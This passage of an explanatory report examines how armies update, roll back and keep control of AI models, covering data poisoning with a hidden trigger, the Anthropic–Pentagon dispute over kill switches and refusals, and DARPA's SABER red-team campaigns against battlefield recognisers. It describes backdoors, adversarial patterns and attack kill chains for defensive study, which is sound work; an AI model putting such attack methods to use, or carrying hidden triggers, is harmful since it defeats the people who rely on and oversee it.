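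An attacker who has broken into the Director can't do this, because he lacks the offline keys. If the developers had never raised the counters, he could send the fleet any old version, so Uptane's guidance advises against that shortcut. It also describes its preferred method as cumbersome. If fetching the offline keys takes six hours, the recognisers stay off for that long, and the army should include this delay in any estimate of how fast it can recover.

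A rollback authorisation should also expire. Signed lists in Uptane carry an expiry time, so an enemy who records one cannot reuse it indefinitely. The two officers might sign an order that names version 7's hash and the drones it covers, and that expires after 48 hours. A drone that is out of contact for three days will reject the original order when it returns, so the ground station must be able to issue a new one. The drone also needs a trustworthy clock. If it takes the time from satellite signals, an enemy who falsifies them can make an expired order look current.

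Uptane's guidance covers fleets that a military wants to update itself. In the arrangement the guidance describes as likely to be more common, the fleet's owner runs the Director and the manufacturer runs the Image repository. The owner has complete control over which updates its vehicles install, but attackers who break into its Director could mix incompatible versions. In a stricter arrangement, the manufacturer also has a Director, and vehicles install an update only if both Directors agree. This protects better against a break-in, but the military's update is held up if the manufacturer doesn't respond.

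Even under the first arrangement, the army may need the manufacturer for a rollback, because the release counters are in the Image repository. To avoid having to contact the manufacturer during a battle, the army could have each new version delivered with a signed authorisation for returning to the previous one, and keep it in a safe. The authorisation would have to remain valid for as long as the new version was in service, which would make it a target for theft.

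### Silent drones and mixed fleets

The 50 drones out of contact still carry version 8, although their recognisers are off. If a drone's recogniser resumed as soon as the heartbeat returned, it would run version 8 again. When contact returns, the ground station should first read the drone's manifest, then send the rollback order before any permission to resume.

Other drones may stay in contact but still fail to change versions, because their storage is full or their batteries are too low for a restart. The fleet will therefore run mixed versions for hours or days, and the ground equipment has to work with all of them. AWS warns that programs on different versions may interpret the same data differently. Suppose version 7 sends the number 4 for an ambulance, but engineers renumbered the list when they added a vehicle type to version 8, so 4 now means a launcher. After the rollback, a drone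 running version 7 correctly recognises an ambulance and sends a 4, but a ground station still on version 8 shows a launcher on the map.

The simplest protection is to send the version number with every nomination and have the ground station reject combinations that nobody has tested. The Uptane standard has a related safeguard, a signed record of which software its owner released at the same time. Six versions in the field allow 36 pairings of drone and ground station, and forbidding most of them is much easier than testing them all.

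### How a better average can hide harm

A new version can be more accurate overall and still be worse at something that matters. Suppose engineers run both versions on the same 10,000 test images. Version 7 gets 9,200 right and version 8 gets 9,400, which looks like a clear improvement. But version 8 fails on 300 images that version 7 got right. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) sorts the results of an update into four groups, which for these figures are:

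| | Version 8 right | Version 8 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7 right | 8,900 | 300 | 9,200 |
| Version 7 wrong | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| Total | 9,400 | 600 | 10,000 |

The 300 new failures are negative flips, and the 500 repairs are positive flips. Yan and colleagues proposed a measure for the failures in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020):

negative flip rate = cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong ÷ all cases

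Here the rate is 3%. Half of version 8's 600 errors are new, although its total is lower than version 7's.

Whether this matters depends on which objects the negative flips affect. Suppose the test set includes 400 ambulances, of which version 7 recognised 380, and all 300 negative flips are among those 380. Version 8 then recognises at most 100 of the 400. An army that looked only at average accuracy would still send version 8 to all 200 drones.

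Users may also not expect a new version's errors. Bansal and colleagues argued in 2019 that a more accurate update can make a person and a model perform worse together, because the person has learned when to trust the old model. Analysts who have spent months with version 7 know that it is good at identifying ambulances and poor at identifying trailers. They check its trailer identifications and accept its ambulance identifications without checking, which is the wrong habit for version 8.

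Retraining a model on old and new data together still produces a high rate of negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, according to *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023). The paper proposes blending the old model's weights with the new model's to reduce them. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that flips are most likely when developers add new categories, which armies will do whenever an enemy fields a new vehicle. The new version can also misclassify images that the old one classified correctly with high confidence, so checking only the doubtful cases would miss some flips.

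An update can also make a model easier to fool in ways that an ordinary test set may not reveal. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes images that the old and new versions both classify correctly, but that only the new version gets wrong after an attacker alters them slightly. Version 8 could match version 7 on every unaltered photograph of a launcher and still be much easier to fool with paint. Testers therefore have to run the altered images through both versions as well.

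These figures also help with the decision to roll back, because a rollback is itself an update. Returning to version 7 fixes 300 errors and brings back 500, so its negative flip rate is 5%. If all errors did equal harm, the army should keep version 8. Rolling back makes sense if the 300 errors do, on average, more than 5/3 times as much harm as the 500. For example, if the 300 are ambulances that version 8 misidentifies and the 500 are trailers that version 7 mistook for vans, the army should go back at once.

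### When going back is the wrong repair

The old version may work poorly if the enemy has changed its tactics since that version was trained. Suppose the army trained version 8 because its opponent had started hiding launchers under new nets. Version 8 finds them but confuses ambulances with lorries. A rollback would fix that error, but the army would miss the hidden launchers again. It might do better to keep version 8 and have people check every vehicle near a hospital or an aid station. Microsoft's guidance for cloud services gives a similar option of switching off the one faulty feature and leaving the rest of the release running.

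The earlier version may have the same fault. If both versions depend on a map that puts a hospital in the wrong place, a rollback would not correct the error. Before ordering a rollback, engineers should run the earlier version on the recorded inputs that caused the trouble. This may take only minutes, and it shows whether the rollback would have helped.

Poisoned training data is the hardest case for rollback. An enemy might slip images into the training set that train the recogniser to ignore any launcher with a yellow stripe on its roof. The recogniser could pass every test that didn't include such a stripe and enter the archive as a known-good version.

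Suppose investigators find such images in data from April. They roll back from version 8, which dates from May, to version 7, which dates from March. A month later they learn that the enemy began in February, so version 7 is poisoned too, and the fleet has spent a month flying with a recogniser that everyone believed was clean. To avoid this, they should find the earliest suspicious image, then go back to a version from before that date and test it with the stripe. They need the data versions in the release bundle to tell which images trained which model.

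If engineers made each version by training the previous one further, they have to restart from weights that predate the poisoning. Deleting the bad images from the archive is not enough, because version 8 would have inherited the fault through version 7's weights, and version 9 could inherit it as well. If the fault was in a model that the army downloaded as a starting point, every version may have it, in which case no rollback will help.

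The alternative to a rollback is a forward fix, a new version that corrects the fault. It can keep what version 8 learned about the nets and relearn to recognise ambulances. But collecting images, retraining and testing might take a week, and the new version will have negative flips of its own. A rollback takes less time and restores behaviour that people already know. The two work well together, since the fleet can fly version 7 while engineers prepare version 9.

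American lawmakers have paid more attention to fixing models with new versions than to restoring old ones. The Coons–Reed bill would have the director of operational testing check that engineers can reprogram weapons quickly. Speed is useful because an enemy who changes his camouflage nets every month will defeat an army that updates its recogniser once a year. However, unless testing is equally quick, faster reprogramming mostly means that untested versions arrive sooner. If an army sends out 12 versions a year and one in ten is bad, it should expect to need a rollback about once a year. The director should therefore also check how quickly engineers can restore an earlier version.

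### Outputs that have already gone out

Rolling back a model does not correct the answers it has already given. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) revealed that the report was false and that its author had used AI.

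An analyst at Special Operations Command had put information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, according to the summary of CNN's story in Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard official report, and sent it out. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the report more closely and stopped the operation. One source told CNN that the incident almost started a war.

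The account relies on unnamed sources, four of whom described the preparations. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

Even if engineers had discovered the chatbot's mistake an hour after the report went out and immediately restored an earlier version, the aircraft would still have taken off, because the officers were acting on a document that looked like any other. A rollback might not have prevented the next mistake either, since chatbots of every version sometimes make things up. The second use of AI did much of the damage by making a guess look like checked intelligence.

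The military needed a way to recall the report. If each document carried a permanent label naming the model and version behind it, staff could search for everything a withdrawn version had produced, send each recipient a correction, and look for orders that relied on that material. The label would have to survive copying and reformatting. It would also have shown the first reader that the manifest needed checking. According to CNN's sources, cited in The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, similar errors had happened before and there were no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets.

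The invented fleet would have the same problem on a larger scale. If version 8 flew for eight hours a day for ten days before the army withdrew it, it would have made 1.92 million nominations, too many to check by eye. Engineers could run version 7 over the stored footage and list the disagreements, but if the two versions differed on 8% of it, as they did on the test images, staff would still have more than 150,000 nominations to check. They should start with those that have reached a target list or a commander's briefing, because a mistake there can kill someone.

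A model's false outputs can also enter the training data for the next version. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) warns that without continuous validation, decisions come to rest on a system's own outputs instead of verified conditions, and errors then spread. The essay is about command decisions, but the same thing can happen in training. Suppose version 8 labels parked lorries as launchers, and analysts accept those labels and file them in the archive. The army rolls back to version 7 but later trains version 9 on the archive, and version 9 repeats the error. Withdrawing a version should therefore include quarantining the labels it produced.

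### What armed forces have published about updates

*Commoditizing AI/ML Models* (Fairfield, Hyde and McCormick, 2024), a US Army paper, describes Griffin Analytics, software that predicts when helicopter parts will need maintenance. At the time, XVIII Airborne Corps, the Army Reserve Aviation Command and Central Command were using it. Soldiers develop the software, so the Army owns the code, and the modular design lets them plug in new models without replacing the whole system. In principle, this should also make it easier to restore an earlier model.

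Nobody had told the developers how accurate a new model had to be, and the same problem applies to rollback. Staff and cadets at the military academy at West Point built a simulation to find out. It uses a model's sensitivity (the share of real breakdowns it predicts) and how far ahead it can predict them to estimate how many aircraft would be ready to fly. A model that catches 90% of breakdowns but only one flying hour ahead is almost useless, because the spare part will not arrive in time. The simulation could also be used to set a rollback trigger, by showing how far a model's sensitivity can fall before readiness suffers. Fairfield and colleagues use it only for choosing models to buy, and their article does not discuss withdrawing one.

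Speed is also the main theme elsewhere. The US Navy's Project AMMO, run with the Defense Innovation Unit, aimed to cut the time needed to update the recognition models on underwater drones from months to days. Fairfield and her colleagues cite the war in Ukraine as evidence that armies will have to develop and buy small AI-enabled systems, such as first-person-view drones, much faster than they do now.

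There is little public evidence that armed forces practise returning fielded models to earlier versions. An armed force could time a rollback drill and publish how long it took and how many units it missed, without revealing anything about how its recognition model works.

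## Who controls a model supplied by a company

An army can roll back a model only if it still has access to an earlier version. If its own engineers trained the model, it only has to maintain their archive, but a company that supplies a model may decide which versions exist, where they run and when to withdraw them.

The army needs four powers over a supplied model. It must be able to stop the model, freeze a version so that the one in use is still the one that passed its tests, and return to an earlier version when a new one turns out badly. It must also be able to continue without the supplier, which might go bankrupt or fall out with the government. Having one of these powers doesn't guarantee the others. For example, an army that can disconnect a service may be unable to prevent the company from replacing the model.

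### Where the model runs

Suppose the headquarters of the invented drone fleet uses a company's language model to write about 400 reports a day from confirmed sightings. The model could run on the company's own cloud, which the headquarters reaches over a network, or on a classified cloud, in data centres that the government controls and keeps off the public internet. Or the company could hand over the weights for the army to run on its own machines.

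| Power | Company's cloud | Classified cloud | Weights held by the army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the model | The army can stop using it, and the company can cut it off | The army or the cloud operator | The army |
| Freeze a version | The company, unless it has promised to keep one fixed | The army, by refusing replacements | The army |
| Return to an earlier version | The company, while it still runs one | The army, if somebody kept a copy | The army, if it kept the whole release bundle |
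| Continue without the supplier | Nobody | The army, while its licence and the cloud last | The army, if it has the hardware, staff and legal right |

The table leaves out some of the companies involved. A commercial firm often runs the classified cloud, and the model may reach the army inside a third firm's software. Either firm could interrupt the service even if the model's maker did nothing. An army that holds the weights avoids most of these dependencies, but it still needs racks of specialised chips to run a large language model. The drones' recogniser is a simpler case because it has to run on the drones, where its maker can't reach it anyway.

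### The quarrel over Claude

In March 2026 Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's under secretary for research and engineering, said he had had a "holy, holy cow" moment over the department's AI contracts. Mike Stone of Reuters reported that Michael had found dozens of restrictions in those covering the commands responsible for air operations over Iran, China and South America. Michael said that if an operator broke the terms of service, the model could in theory "just stop in the middle of an operation".

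American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, a large language model made by the U.S. company Anthropic, in 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required "any lawful use" wording in every contract for AI services. The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

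On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later remarked that he was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase them out. Hegseth signed the formal supply-chain risk designation on 3 March.

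Michael put the department's case most fully in a four-page memorandum of 2 March, which the order quotes. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or alter its behaviour during a war, and that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also accused Anthropic of seeking an approval role in operational decisions. His later explanation was that the company's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. If so, he was right to object, because an officer with a minute to decide has no time to call a supplier. In a podcast quoted by SecurityWeek, he said he needed a partner "who's not going to wig out in the middle". He told DefenseScoop that the department wanted guardrails but would not let suppliers set its rules for operation.

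Anthropic's chief executive publicly argued the opposite. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said Claude was already widely used for mission-critical work such as intelligence analysis. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he argued that current technology could not do some things safely and reliably. In emails to Michael, he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

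### Could Anthropic have switched it off?

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told a court that the company had no back door or remote "kill switch". According to AI News (2026), he added that Anthropic could supply updates only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider, Amazon Web Services. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company repeated the point in its appeal and argued that the Pentagon could test its models before deploying them.

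The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what users type into it. The limits on its use were contractual and could not be enforced by technical means. This evidence came from an Anthropic executive, who had an obvious interest, but the government produced nothing to rebut it. According to S&P Global, the government's lawyer did not dispute at a hearing in March that Anthropic lacked access after deployment.

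The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his declaration of 24 March he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. By the summer the government mainly feared a "poisoned" new version.

On this evidence, the department could already stop Claude or freeze it at its current version. Claude can't receive small fixes as ordinary software does, so Anthropic has to train a complete replacement. The department and its cloud providers test each replacement before approving it, and they could keep the old version if they disliked the new one. Once they had installed a replacement, they could go back only if somebody had kept the earlier model.

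It is reasonable to fear a poisoned update, because a language model could have a hidden trigger like the yellow stripe in the earlier example. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model, so its case against Anthropic in particular rested on trust. A model from another supplier would still need independent tests and a clean older version to roll back to.

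The department was weakest on the fourth power. Claude was embedded in its work through contractors such as Palantir, and removing it could take months, according to a Defense One report cited by Fortune (2026). A week after the ban, Fortune (2026) reported that the military was still using Claude in the war on Iran, where AI was helping to identify possible targets quickly. Although the department had formally called Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had ordered the company to keep serving it for up to six months, and Trump had threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic was unhelpful.

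### Two laws and two rulings

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. It held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and denied it due process. It also held that the designation didn't fit the law Hegseth had used, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, not a company that is stubborn in open contract negotiations. The court accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

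Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the company challenged that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the department. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions the department considered necessary and permitted. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions, but thought the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

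Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. This appears to be a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also examined. The incident is poor evidence about the military's version because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the one built for national-security users, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

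But the majority identified a way a model could stop working without anyone pressing a switch. Companies train language models to refuse certain requests, and a copy on an isolated network will refuse them too. If the fleet's model refused to write reports about launchers near a school, its maker would have caused a stoppage without access to the headquarters. The army can check for such refusals by giving each new version several hundred real requests before accepting it. Freezing the accepted version then prevents later training from adding new refusals, although the tests may have missed a rare one.

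Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court takes the case, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it.

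### What OpenAI agreed to

The department reached an agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on the day it broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes passages from the contract and the company's explanation of them. The two suppliers' arrangements differ in ways that affect the four powers:

| | Anthropic, before the break | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
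| Permitted uses | Contract prohibits autonomous lethal warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | "All lawful purposes", with limits on surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons |
| Where it runs | Government systems, through partner firms | Cloud only, with no copies on devices in the field |
| Safeguards in operation | A monitor that scores requests but can't block them, and whose scores Anthropic can't see | A "safety stack" that OpenAI runs and updates |
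| Supplier's staff | No access to the deployed model | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances |

OpenAI seems to have more technical control over its running service than Anthropic had over Claude. OpenAI can update its classifiers, which are smaller models that check for forbidden uses. If a new classifier blocked too much, the service could start refusing ordinary requests even though the main model had not changed. The department accepted this arrangement within hours of denouncing Anthropic for seeking a veto. It may have trusted OpenAI more, or it may have cared more about the words "all lawful purposes" than about who could interrupt the service.

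OpenAI argues that its terms protect its limits better than a usage policy alone, and they probably do, because its own staff can check for violations. It also says that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, which it won't supply. A weapon that has to work out of contact would need one, but a drone with a good radio link could receive its orders from a model in a distant data centre. The contract would have to prevent that use, but it bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

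The company says later changes in law or policy won't loosen these limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed. The published passage gives a date for Directive 3000.09, but only in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control mentions "Department policy" without a date, so a lawyer could argue that a new policy would change what the contract allows.

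OpenAI can terminate the contract if the government breaks its terms. The published passages of the contract don't give the department a notice period, a right to earlier versions or any service after termination, though the full contract may. OpenAI says it asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. If other suppliers accepted them, their contracts would have the same gaps.

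### Putting the four powers in a contract

Version pinning is the usual way to freeze a model on somebody else's cloud. Each request names an exact version, and the service either answers with that version or returns an error. The pin has to cover the whole release bundle, including the supplier's instructions to the model and any filters around it. Otherwise the headquarters might discover after a filter update that every report containing the word "warhead" is rejected. The contract could require the company to send filter changes to the army's testers a week in advance, with an exception for emergencies.

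Suppliers retire old models to free expensive chips for new ones, so a pin is only useful while the version still exists. How long it has to exist depends on how long the army spends testing its replacement:

time left to go back = retention period after the new version's release − time spent testing the new version

Suppose a supplier releases a version every three months and keeps the previous one available for six months after each release. The army starts testing each version on the day of its release and takes four months. After it puts the new version into service, it can go back to the previous one for only two months. The next version won't be ready until a month later, so for one month in every three the army has no approved version to fall back on. Keeping the previous version for seven months would close the gap.

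If testing took seven months and the company still kept the old version available for only six, the army would lose the old version a month before it had approved the new one. The headquarters would then have to use a model that was still being tested or write 400 reports a day by hand.

The army could also close the gap by shortening its tests. If they took one month instead of four, it would have five months to return to the old version. This would suit officials who want new models in service quickly. But shorter tests let more bad versions through, so the army would need the old version more often. It would do better to negotiate a longer retention period first and then see how much it can safely shorten the tests.

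If the army held its own copy of the weights, it would not face the deadline. Companies resist this because the weights of a leading model are among their most valuable property, and every extra copy gives thieves another target. One compromise is escrow, in which the army stores an encrypted copy and an independent party holds the key. The contract sets out when that party must release the key, for example if the supplier goes bankrupt or ends the service. The army still needs machines that can run the model. Somebody should also load the copy every few months and check its answers to a fixed set of questions, because an untested copy may be missing a file.

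The army also needs a legal right to go on using the model after the contract ends. Suppliers will argue hardest over this clause, because the threat of termination may be their only means of enforcing limits on use. The contract could let existing uses continue for six months but forbid new ones. The army would have time to switch to another model, and the supplier would know that its model wasn't going into a new weapon in the meantime.

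Replacing a model takes less time if a second supplier's model is already installed. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, yet the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. The headquarters could send 40 of its 400 daily reports to a second company's model. Staff would learn how it behaves, and engineers would keep its prompts up to date, since instructions written for one model often work badly on another. The two models shouldn't depend on the same data centre, because a single power failure would then stop both.

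The only convincing test of the fourth power is to cut the supplier off. The headquarters could block all traffic to the company, send the company's engineers home and carry on working. Some dependencies may show up within an hour, such as a login page that needs the company's servers. A three-day trial would miss a licence file that renews itself every 30 days, so the trial should last longer than the longest renewal period, or the testers should move the clocks forward on a spare system. They should also try a rollback during the trial, in case the only person who knows how to do one is a company engineer.

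### Whether the supplier should be able to suspend the service

A supplier may be the first to learn that its model is unsafe. Suppose a hospital finds that a model the fleet's headquarters also uses ignores the last page of any document longer than 50 pages, and the company confirms the fault within an hour, before anyone at the headquarters has noticed it. If the company can suspend the model, the faulty reports stop at once, but if it can only telephone, they continue until somebody answers, believes the warning and has the authority to act.

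The supplier's engineers also know the model better than its users do. Amodei told Michael in January that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from a wish to second-guess the department about operations. That knowledge is a good reason to listen to a supplier, but it doesn't by itself mean the supplier should control the kill switch.

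A company that can't see what the army is doing can't judge how much harm a suspension will do. If it cuts the service while headquarters is warning troops about a launcher, it causes a false stop when the troops most need the model. An enemy could also steal access to a remote switch or bribe an employee to use it. Voters can't remove a company the way they can remove a government that fights a war badly. Hegseth's objection to a private veto over military operations would be sound against any supplier that actually had one, though his language about Anthropic was intemperate.

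For operational systems, it is probably better to give the supplier a duty to warn than a power to suspend the model. The supplier would have to report a serious fault to a duty officer within an hour, and that officer would have the authority to stop the model without asking anyone. An officer who kept it running would have to record why, so that investigators could later judge the decision. But an army in the middle of a battle may ignore good warnings. For office work, where a day's interruption does little harm, the army could let the supplier suspend the service.

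Cutting the supplier off from the system can also make faults easier to miss. Anthropic could neither interfere with the Claude models on government networks nor see them misbehave. The monitor on those models recorded risk scores that never reached the company. If nobody in the department reads such scores, both organisations may miss a fault that either could have found.

Governments can also order a suspension. On 12 June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic announced that it would "abruptly disable" them for every user, according to a Reuters report reproduced in West Coast Stat Views' *Another one of those stories that we really need Patrick Boyle for* (2026). The company said the government had not given specific details of the national-security concern. Two days before the order,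 Amodei had called for mandatory testing of such models by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. An independent finding would be a better reason for a suspension than an unexplained order, because users could check whether the fault affected them.

The June order also shows how an ally could lose a model because of a decision in Washington. An allied army that relied on either model through Anthropic's cloud would have lost access, perhaps without learning why. The Pentagon can take a dispute with an American supplier to its own government and, as Hegseth's threat showed, may be able to compel the company to continue, but an ally can do neither. An ally that held the weights on its own servers could keep running the model, but doing so might break American export rules, and it would receive no new versions. A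 prudent ally would therefore keep a second model that no foreign government can withdraw, even a weaker one, and use it for some of the daily work.

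## How a red team tests a fielded system

In the tests described so far, engineers choose a fault and watch how the system and its operators cope with it. A red team instead plays the enemy, with a military goal such as moving a missile launcher past the invented fleet of drones, and has to find a weakness that helps it reach that goal. The army learns from these attempts which weaknesses exist and what an enemy could gain from them.

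Researchers have fooled AI models many times, but mostly in laboratories. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for proposals from the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), explains why these attacks may not work on a battlefield. The researchers usually have the model's weights and can alter its input exactly as they like. They seldom have to work out how an enemy would steal the weights or get an altered image in front of the camera. They also tend to test single pictures, whereas a drone films a lorry from changing distances and angles, in changing light, and its camera processes each picture before the model receives it.

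DARPA treats laboratory results as an upper bound on how well attacks work, and calls it an open question whether they would work as well in practice. This is reasonable for a single attack, but an enemy can also combine several attacks or repeat a weak one until it works, and testing one technique on one model does not measure the effect of either.

### The stages of a simulated campaign

DARPA calls harm to an AI's output an "attack effect" and the method of causing it an "attack vector". An "AI kill chain" is a sequence of steps that uses one or more vectors to produce an effect.

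In a simulated campaign against the invented fleet, the red team would begin with reconnaissance. It would watch when the drones fly, read what the army and its suppliers have published, and work out which parts of the system it could reach. It would then gain access, perhaps to an archive of training images or just to a road the drones film. It would prepare an effect and rehearse it on a substitute recogniser, since any attempt on the real one might alert the defenders. When the launcher was ready to move, the team would deliver the effect and check whether the drones had reported anything.

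The campaign succeeds only if the launcher completes its journey without being reported. A laboratory might count two seconds of misclassified frames as a success, but the campaign has still failed if the recogniser then reports the launcher.

Every stage can go wrong, so the chances multiply. In an invented example, the team has an 80% chance of learning enough, a 50% chance of gaining access, a 60% chance that the effect works in field conditions and an 80% chance of delivering it on time:

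0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.19

The campaign succeeds about 19% of the time, even if the same effect fooled the model on 95% of images in the laboratory. Halving any one of the four chances halves the campaign's chance of success, so the defenders can work on whichever stage is easiest to obstruct. But a determined enemy will probably have more than one route, and a second, independent route with the same odds raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 35%.

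DARPA sorts the methods into four broad classes:

| Class | What the red team does | Example against the invented fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Changes what the sensors see | Decoys, nets or patterned covers |
| On the AI itself | Exploits what the model has learned, through its inputs or its training data | A pattern that makes a launcher look like a lorry to the recogniser |
| Cyber | Breaks into the computers that store, train or deliver the model | Theft of the recogniser's weights |
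| Electronic | Uses radio or other energy to disturb sensors and data links | Interference that spoils the video before the recogniser analyses it |

During a campaign, the red team can use one class of attack to help another. For example, if it steals the model's weights, it can use them to design a better pattern for the covers, even if the theft itself does no visible damage.

An attack can also start long before a drone takes off. Bastian's (2025) slides for bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, mark eight weak points between a drone's sensors and its model's output. An enemy might stage scenes where the army collects training images, alter images in the database, or tamper with the finished model. The effects of such attacks may survive a rollback, as the yellow stripe example showed. During a flight, the enemy might disturb the sensors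 or the data feed, or show the camera an object that causes an error. It might also probe the model to learn how it works, which does no harm until the enemy uses that knowledge in a later attack.

Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian manages DARPA's SABER programme. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he complained that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" when an enemy could attack anything around it.

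### What DARPA set out to learn

The programme's premise, stated on DARPA's web page *SABER*, is that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown" because nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. Bastian told bidders that operational AI red-teaming did not exist.

He compared AI security with ordinary cybersecurity, which the US Defense Department tests in six phases. These begin with working out the requirements and end with adversarial assessment, in which a red team attacks without the owners' help. For AI, he found rough equivalents of only the first three phases, and the third consisted of looking for weaknesses in isolation. The department also lacked suitable tools, procedures, testing grounds and rules for certifying AI red teams.

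An agency seeking money for a new programme has a reason to describe the gap as total, and some relevant work may be secret. But the claim is an awkward admission, because the same slides show AI-enabled drones and gun turrets that armed forces were already using.

SABER is a 24-month programme with three groups of participants. Contractors develop attack techniques, and one contractor combines them into a common toolkit. Other research teams, the blue teams, supply the AI-enabled systems and support the experiments. A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and assesses the results. The contractors and the government team make up the red team.

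The government team therefore helps evaluate its own work. Its members know the systems and the attacks better than an outsider, but they also have a reason to report a good score. An independent evaluator could at least check the measurements of vehicle speed and mission success.

DARPA gives the red team no access in advance. The team has to obtain any database passwords, sensor backdoors or model weights it wants during the campaign. The exercises include a working pipeline for retraining the models, so the team can try to poison the training data as well as fool the trained recogniser.

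DARPA's later *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) qualifies this. The red team will receive general information about its targets, and the experiments will compare what DARPA calls white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box access, which range roughly from full knowledge of a model to almost none.

The comparison shows how much protection comes from keeping the weights secret. If an attack on the invented fleet works only when the red team has the weights, the army should worry most about captured drones, since each one carries a copy. If the attack works just as well without them, encrypting the weights will not help much.

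### Two exercises of nine months

In the first exercise, an autonomous ground vehicle drives cross-country to a destination. The blue team tries to raise its average speed, and the red team tries to reduce it by interfering with what the AI perceives. The vehicle will probably have ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The red team has to consider several sensors at once, because the lidar may still detect an obstacle even if the team fools the camera.

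The second exercise uses rotary-wing drones, which probably have only ordinary and thermal cameras. The red team tries to make them fail at reconnaissance and strike missions. The drones' developers are adding AI so they can finish a mission after an enemy jams the link to their human controllers. The exercise should show whether the AI gives the enemy something new to attack.

Each exercise lasts nine months and contains four experiments of about a week each, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first, the red team uses existing tools to set a baseline. In the other three, it also uses whatever the contractors have developed. The red team can learn from each experiment, but it does not exchange information with the blue team while one is running. DARPA also plans to vary how easy the attacks are to notice. This matters because a supervisor can switch off a recogniser that is obviously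 wrong.

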